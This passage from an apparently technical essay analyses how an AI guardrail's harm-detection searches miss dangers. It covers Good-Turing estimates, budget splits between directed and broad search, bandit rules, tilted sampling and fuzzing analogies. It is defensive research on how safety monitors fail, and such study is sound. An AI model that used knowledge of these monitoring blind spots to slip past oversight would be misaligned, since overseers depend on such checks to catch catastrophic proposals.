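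Sorting examples into kinds is hard even when the kinds are real. Böhme cites a study in which even experts were right only about 60 per cent of the time when judging whether two photographed bumblebees belonged to the same species. Differently worded descriptions of famine may be no easier to match. The estimate will be too high if a reviewer mistakes a rewording for a new kind, and too low if the reviewer mistakes a new danger for an old one.

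### When the rarest kind does the most damage

None of the three methods measures how bad each kind is. Suppose the kinds already found have a combined probability of 2 per cent and would kill 1,000 people each, which makes 20 expected deaths. Suppose also that the unfound kinds have a combined probability of 0.4 per cent. If a tenth of that probability comes from a kind that would kill a million people, that kind adds 400 expected deaths, 20 times the total for the kinds already found. Another search with the same counts could be missing only minor harms.

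Searching longer reduces the missing probability, but the expected damage may hardly fall if the worst kinds are also the rarest. Suppose enough draws have reduced the chance of a new kind to 0.004 per cent. If only one kind remains, with that probability, and it would kill a billion people, the expected deaths are still 40,000. Designers would have to decide how much missing probability to accept based on the worst outcome they think possible, and the counts contain no information about that outcome.

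*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) considers software defects that users can reach only through another undiscovered defect. However many of these there are, the chance that a user reaches any of them is at most the chance of encountering the defect that leads to them, so testers can limit this probability without knowing what the later defects are. The same reasoning applies to catastrophes that can happen only after another unfound one, but it does not limit how much damage they could do.

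### Which of the three gaps counting can measure

These estimates apply to the search gap, most reliably to the part due to chance. If a sound sampler has missed some dangers in a limited number of draws, Good–Turing can estimate how likely the next draw is to reveal one of them, and designers can weigh that against the effort of continuing. Some methods also use this estimate to choose which search to run next. Good–Turing cannot measure the part of the gap due to missing modes.

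Measuring the recognition gap requires a different kind of count. Designers could draw 300 hypotheses at random from those the predicate classifies as harmless and ask people to read them. If the readers see no catastrophe in any of them, the share they would call catastrophic is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Such a sample would still miss the monopoly hypothesis, which has a posterior of 0.002, more than half the time. It would also measure only how often the readers disagree with the predicate, and the readers may have blind spots too.

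Counting draws cannot measure the representation gap, because a danger that the system's language cannot express never appears in a draw. An estimate of 0.4 per cent for unfound kinds therefore cannot be used as the probability of the catch-all hypothesis, which also includes those dangers.

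## How to divide a fixed search budget

Designers have to divide their effort between directed and broad search before they know what either will miss. A small invented model shows which facts matter most to the decision.

### Two dangers and 1,000 draws

Suppose there are two dangers, one that the harm predicate recognises, like the poison, and one that it doesn't, like the monopoly. Each danger's weight is its probability times its severity, written wR for the recognised danger and wU for the unrecognised one. The guardrail can make N draws before it has to decide. T of them come from a harm-directed search and the other N − T from a broad one.

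Each directed draw finds the recognised danger with probability a and never finds the other. Each broad draw finds either danger with probability c. People read the results of the broad search, and for now they recognise any danger they see. If a is small, the probability that T directed draws all miss is close to e^(−aT), so the expected weight left unfound is

wR × e^(−aT − c(N−T)) + wU × e^(−c(N−T))

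Switching a draw from broad to directed search lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where these effects cancel, which happens at

T = (1 ÷ a) × ln[wR(a − c) ÷ (wU × c)]

as long as this is between 0 and N. Take N = 1,000, a = 0.05, c = 0.002, wR = 0.9 and wU = 0.1. The formula gives about 108 directed draws.

| Directed draws | Broad draws | Expected weight left unfound |
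|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.037 |
| 158 | 842 | 0.019 |
| 108 | 892 | 0.017 |
| 58 | 942 | 0.023 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.135 |

The broad search gets most of the budget, although the recognised danger has nine-tenths of the weight, because the directed search is fast. With 108 draws, the directed search misses the recognised danger less than once in 200 runs, so more directed draws would add little. The table also shows that making 50 too many directed draws worsens the result less than making 50 too few.

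The best number of directed draws, T, does not grow with the budget, N. The budget affects the total only through the factor e^(−cN), which multiplies both terms equally, so it does not move the minimum. With 10,000 draws, the directed search should still get 108 and the broad search the other 9,892. With 200 draws, the broad search should get 92, which would remove only 17 per cent of the unrecognised weight. With fewer than 108 draws, all of them should be directed.

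Nobody can measure wU, but a rough guess is enough, because T depends on the logarithm of wR ÷ wU. If wU is 0.01 and wR is 0.99, the best T rises only from 108 to 155.

If reviewers recognise only one in ten of the unrecognised dangers the search shows them, the best T is 122, and the weight left unfound rises from 0.017 to 0.084. Keeping T at 108 would leave almost the same weight unfound, so designers in this position would gain far more from better reviewers than from a better split.

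### When caution is the better purchase

If the broad search is much worse at finding rare dangers, with c = 0.000002, the best T is about 246. The other 754 draws together remove only 0.15 per cent of wU. The broad search would need about 350,000 draws to have an even chance of finding the unrecognised danger.

Caution is then a better use of the budget. Suppose a sealed greenhouse trial would reveal a tenth of unrecognised dangers, whatever their cause. At this value of c, the trial removes as much weight as 53,000 broad draws, compared with only 53 at the earlier value of 0.002. A stricter threshold needs no extra draws, though it blocks more of the useful actions. LawZero's design includes some caution of this sort, since Bengio and colleagues recommend a conservative margin for the guardrail to allow for errors in its estimates.

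The model's assumptions are weak. It keeps a and c constant, but a real search may speed up when it reaches a new region or stall when its target is misleading. It also includes only one danger of each kind. If half the recognised weight belonged to a second danger that directed draws found at a rate of 0.005, the best T would rise from 108 to about 382. The model also assumes that the weights are known and that every draw uses the same amount of the budget, though a broad draw that a person has to read may use far more than a directed draw that a computer scores.

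### Letting the finds decide

Designers who do not know a and c could adjust the split as results come in. Statisticians call this a bandit problem because each search resembles a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", with an unknown payout.

Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier studied a version that is close to the guardrail's. The operators of a power grid may have only tens of minutes to work out which of more than 100,000 possible faults could bring it down. They cannot simulate every fault, so they draw faults from a distribution designed to favour dangerous ones. But any such distribution usually favours only a few of the dangerous faults and rarely produces the rest. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, suggest building several distributions from different engineering assumptions, and give a rule for choosing which to draw from next. After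 t draws in total, each source has the score

(dangers that have appeared once in all, in a draw from this source) ÷ n + C × √(ln(4t) ÷ n)

where n is the number of draws from that source. The first part is the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that its next draw reveals a new danger. The second part is a bonus for sources with few draws, so that early bad luck doesn't rule one out. The next draw comes from the source with the highest score. A directed search that keeps returning the same toxin would soon have no dangers that had appeared only once, and the rule would turn to the broad search without anyone having to estimate a or c.

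Bubeck and colleagues compare their rule with an oracle that always knows which source has the most left to find. With K sources, they prove that the rule's expected shortfall after t draws is at most about 17√(Kt ln t), plus smaller terms. With two searches and 1,000 draws, the full bound is about 2,900 dangers, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the number of draws. The bound becomes informative only above roughly 10,000 draws. It is also too pessimistic for long runs, as the paper explains, because the rule can still find a danger it missed earlier.

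Another theorem puts an upper limit on how long the rule takes until little is left undiscovered in any source. This guarantee is also very weak for rare dangers. With two searches, the theorem guarantees that the undiscovered dangers in each have a total probability below 0.4 per cent only after more than 100 million draws.

The rule did better in simulations than these bounds suggest. In one simulation with seven sources, the share of interesting items halved from each source to the next, from 51.2 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The rule clearly beat an equal split, even with only 128 items per source, but the oracle did much better than both. According to the paper's formulas for very large problems, the rule would need 43 per cent fewer draws than an equal split to bring the undiscovered share below 0.4 per cent in every source.

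The simulations used much smaller bonuses than the theory requires. The theorem on the shortfall requires C to be about 4.2. After 500 draws from each of two searches, the bonus would be 0.54, far larger than any plausible difference between the Good–Turing estimates, so the rule would divide the draws almost equally. The simulations used values of C from 0.5 down to 0.02. At 0.02 the bonus is only 0.003, so the estimates can affect the division, but the theorem no longer applies.

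To use the rule, a system has to observe which source each find came from, whether it has appeared before, and whether it is dangerous. Judging danger is a serious difficulty for a guardrail. If the system uses the harm predicate to do this, the rule gives the broad search no credit for finding the monopoly and may therefore move the budget to the directed search. If people judge the finds, the system has to wait for them. Counting every new hypothesis as dangerous would avoid both problems, but the rule would then give credit for trivial finds.

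The theory also assumes that no two searches can find the same danger, but a broad search can find the poison too. Bubeck and colleagues give an example that shows why this matters. Applied to the microbe, their example allows two draws from three searches. The first search always finds the poison. The second finds the poison or the ruined harvests, with probability 0.4 each, and the third finds the poison or the monopoly, also with probability 0.4 each. Using the first search and then either of the others finds 1.4 distinct dangers on average. Using the second and third finds 1.44, because one of them may well find the poison anyway.

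*Nonparametric Bayesian multi-armed bandits for single cell experiment design* (2019) allows sources to share kinds. It combines a Bayesian version of the Good–Turing estimate with Thompson sampling, which draws a random guess about each source from the current posterior and uses the source with the best guess. *Multivariate Species Sampling Models* (2025) also discusses choosing which population to sample next, with a reward of one for each new species. Rewarding every new species equally suits a survey of genetic variants, but a guardrail should give more weight to a famine than to a mild rash.

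### Severity and repeated finds

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, weight each failure by its consequences. They replayed 824 recorded trials of an AI agent on 70 airline customer-service tasks to compare rules for allocating a limited number of trials. Before the replay, each task received an impact score, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an irreversible action. The table gives the impact of the failures each rule found, as a percentage of the most any rule could have found with the same number of trials.

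| Rule | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 25 | 37 | 81 |
| Highest known risk, with 10% of trials chosen at random | 82 | 83 | 99.9 |
| Thompson sampling, using the features of each task | 86 | 90 | 99.7 |

Learning helps most when the budget is small. With 50 trials, the equal split used 34 per cent of them on tasks that did not fail in any recorded trial, compared with 2.8 per cent for Thompson sampling.

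These results are less relevant to a guardrail than they look. All 70 tasks and their impact scores were available from the start, so the rules could not miss a kind of failure by never generating it. The measure also counts the same failure each time it recurs. With up to 17 recorded trials per task, three unreliable high-impact tasks could in principle use up a budget of 50. Counting repeats is reasonable for measuring how reliable an agent is, but a guardrail gains little from drawing the poison hypothesis repeatedly.

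Nguyen and Garnett (2022), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, give less reward for each further find of the same kind. In their main version, m finds of one kind are worth ln(1 + m) in total, so the first adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth 0.095. Suppose a search has already found nine versions of the poison hypothesis. A candidate with a 50 per cent chance of being a tenth has an expected value of 0.048, while one with a 10 per cent chance of being the first monopoly hypothesis has an expected value of 0.069. The search should therefore examine the possible monopoly hypothesis.

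Their method also looks ahead. For each possible result of testing a candidate, it estimates how much the remaining tests could find if they were all run at once. It then picks the candidate with the highest average estimate. In one experiment, nine groups of active drug compounds were hidden among 100,000 other molecules, and each search could test 500. The table shows the average results for three versions of the method, which differ only in what they reward.

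| What the search rewards | Active compounds found | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Every find equally | 415 | 13.8 |
| The square root of the finds in each group | 304 | 21.1 |
| The logarithm of the finds in each group | 269 | 23.4 |

The logarithmic version's diversity score was about what twelve finds in every group would give, while the version that rewards all finds equally scored about what three or four in every group would give. Favoring variety reduced this search's finds by about a third. That loss could be acceptable for a guardrail, which mainly needs one good example of each danger.

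Nguyen and Garnett prove that no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result in every case. In their proof, only a small secret set of items reveals the location of a large group of targets, and an efficient search will almost certainly never come across that set.

The method needs a finite list of candidates, the probability that each candidate belongs to each kind, and a correct label for every candidate it tests. It also needs the number of kinds to be known in advance, which Nguyen and Garnett acknowledge will often be unrealistic.

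### One sampler with an adjustable preference for harm

A designer could also replace the two searches with a single sampler and adjust how strongly it favours harm. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, study samplers that try to produce each candidate with a probability proportional to

base probability × e^(β × reward)

A guardrail could use the posterior as the base probability and the harm score as the reward. Setting β to zero gives ordinary sampling, and raising it concentrates the draws on harmful hypotheses. The table shows this for 200 exact draws in the microbe example.

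| β | Share of draws on the poison | Chance of finding the poison | Chance of finding the monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 55% | 33% |
| 5 | 27% | Almost 100% | 25% |
| 10 | 97% | Almost 100% | 1% |

Conditioning on harm removes the monopoly from the draws completely, whereas a moderate tilt only makes it somewhat rarer. Two separate searches would still do slightly better here than the tilt. Ten draws conditioned on harm and 190 ordinary draws would almost certainly find the poison, and would find the monopoly 32 per cent of the time.

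The sampler in the paper has to learn the rewards from noisy feedback on its draws. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh add up the mismatch between the distribution it draws from and the one it should draw from. They prove that in standard settings with β fixed, this total grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws, while the usual bounds for finding a single best option grow with the square root. Going from a thousand draws to a million doubles a logarithmic bound but multiplies a square-root bound by about 32.

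The proof covers two samplers that account for uncertainty about the rewards. One gives each candidate the highest reward still plausible, and the other draws a set of rewards from its posterior. A sampler that uses only its best estimates has a much weaker guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its bound has an extra factor of e^β, which is about 22,000 when β is 10.

The bounds cover both drawing too often where the target is low and drawing too rarely where it is high. The second error resembles a missing mode, but the theorems assume that the sampler can draw exactly from whatever distribution it chooses, which a network with a missing mode cannot do. They also require bounded rewards and feedback on every draw, and the paper contains no experiments. Even a perfect result would show only that the sampler matched its target. If the monopoly's harm score is zero, the target gives it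 a low probability, and a sampler that rarely draws it makes no error by this measure.

### A guaranteed minimum for each search

All these rules depend on feedback, and rare dangers provide very little of it. In the two-danger model, 892 broad draws contain the unrecognised danger 1.8 times on average. Those draws could easily give no sign of the danger, and a rule could then end the broad search.

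A fixed minimum share for each search prevents this. LawZero's Requirement 5.17 sets such a minimum for questions about harm during training. Two of the rules that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested keep choosing 10 per cent of their trials at random. A minimum share doesn't require the system to recognise what it finds, so it is the simplest protection when designers doubt their definition of harm covers every kind of catastrophe.

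Equal floors make little sense if one search is much slower than the other. Suppose a faulty rule gives the broad search only its floor. A floor of 10 per cent would leave 0.082 of the weight unfound, and a floor of 30 per cent would leave 0.055, compared with 0.017 for the best split. If the rule instead gave the directed search only 10 per cent, it would leave less than 0.018. The broad search therefore needs the larger floor in this example, even though it finds less per draw.

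Floors waste some effort when the learning rule is right. With 300 trials, the airline rule that chose 10 per cent of them at random recovered 83 per cent of the possible impact, while Thompson sampling recovered 90 per cent. The random trials may explain part of that gap, but the two rules also differ in how they choose the rest. Nguyen and Garnett compared their own method with methods that gave each kind of target an equal turn. In the drug search with nine groups, their method had a diversity score of 23.4, and the best equal-turn method scored 19.3. In one shopping task, taking equal turns did slightly better, but the margin could be due to chance.

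### Alternating between searches

A system could also switch searches whenever the current one stops producing anything new. In *FISHFUZZ*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a fuzzer that works this way and compared it to a trawler, which spreads a wide net and then slowly closes it. The fuzzer targets every place where an automatic checker could report an error, and one video program had almost 108,000 of them.

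The fuzzer first tries to reach functions, or named blocks of code, that it has not yet run. If it reaches no new function for 30 minutes, it tries to reach more targets inside the functions it has already run. If it reaches no new target for 10 minutes, it concentrates on making the targets it has already reached fail, and favours the least-tested fifth of them. After an hour without a new failure, or as soon as it reaches a new function, it goes back to exploring.

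Zheng and colleagues added this method to two standard fuzzers and ran each on 11 programs, ten times for 60 hours. The average number of bugs rose from 28.7 to 40.1 with one fuzzer and from 18.9 to 38.0 with the other. The comparison with earlier fuzzers used the faster of the two new versions for each of 104 known bugs. That version was faster than the earlier fuzzers on 71 bugs, tied on 8 and was slower on 25. The improvement may not be due to alternation alone, since the method also measures distance to targets differently and lowers the priority of well-tested ones.

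An earlier version of the paper (2022) reports what happened in each phase. The amount of code reached tended to grow while the fuzzer explored and stay level while it attacked known targets, and the fuzzer spent more of its time attacking towards the end. The model's logic would suggest this pattern if the roles were reversed, because the fuzzer's exploration runs out of easy finds first and later effort therefore goes to its targets.

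Alternation suits designers who cannot estimate how much weight to give each danger, because the fuzzer only has to detect when progress stops. But the time limits need tuning. Zheng and colleagues chose theirs for one type of error, and found that other limits produced up to 37 per cent more failures of an easier type. The method also worked less well with only tens of targets, which is closer to the number of categories in most definitions of harm.

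A bigger obstacle for a guardrail is that new hypotheses, unlike the functions in a program, never run out, so the designers would need a firm limit on exploration or a strict test of what counts as new. The fuzzer's cycle is also too slow for a guardrail that has to answer within seconds, because it includes at least 100 minutes without progress.

### Exploring first and revising the definition

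In the two-danger model, the order of the draws makes no difference. The order does matter if people can revise the definition of harm partway through, as Casper and colleagues did when they labelled a model's outputs before searching for failures. Exploring first then gives the directed search a better target. If a reviewer notices the monopoly among the broad results and adds it to the definition, they can use later directed draws to look for other routes to it.

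The benefit is greatest when the guardrail evaluates many similar actions. Suppose adding the monopoly to the predicate raises the chance of finding it from 0.002 per broad draw to 0.05 per directed draw. A 95 per cent chance of finding it in a later case would then take about 60 draws instead of 1,500. One discovery could therefore save over 1,400 draws for each new microbe with the same risk. For a one-off decision, the saving may not justify the time people spend reading.

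Exploring first is also risky if the search might have to stop early. In the model, the expected weight left unfound is 0.10 after 108 directed draws and 0.81 after 108 broad draws. A system that may have to give an answer at any moment should therefore begin with directed draws, even if most of its budget will go to exploration. The look-ahead method of Nguyen and Garnett has the same weakness. In one of the drug searches, it collected less reward than a short-sighted rule at first and overtook it only later.

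When the kinds of catastrophe are uncertain, revising the definition can change what the directed search looks for, which floors and alternation cannot do. But it helps only with dangers that the broad search draws and a reviewer recognises. If the monopoly appears in broad draws at a rate of 0.002 and reviewers recognise it one time in ten, an even chance of adding it to the definition takes about 3,500 broad draws. That is too many for most single decisions, but designers could make these draws in advance and save the directed draws for the proposal itself.
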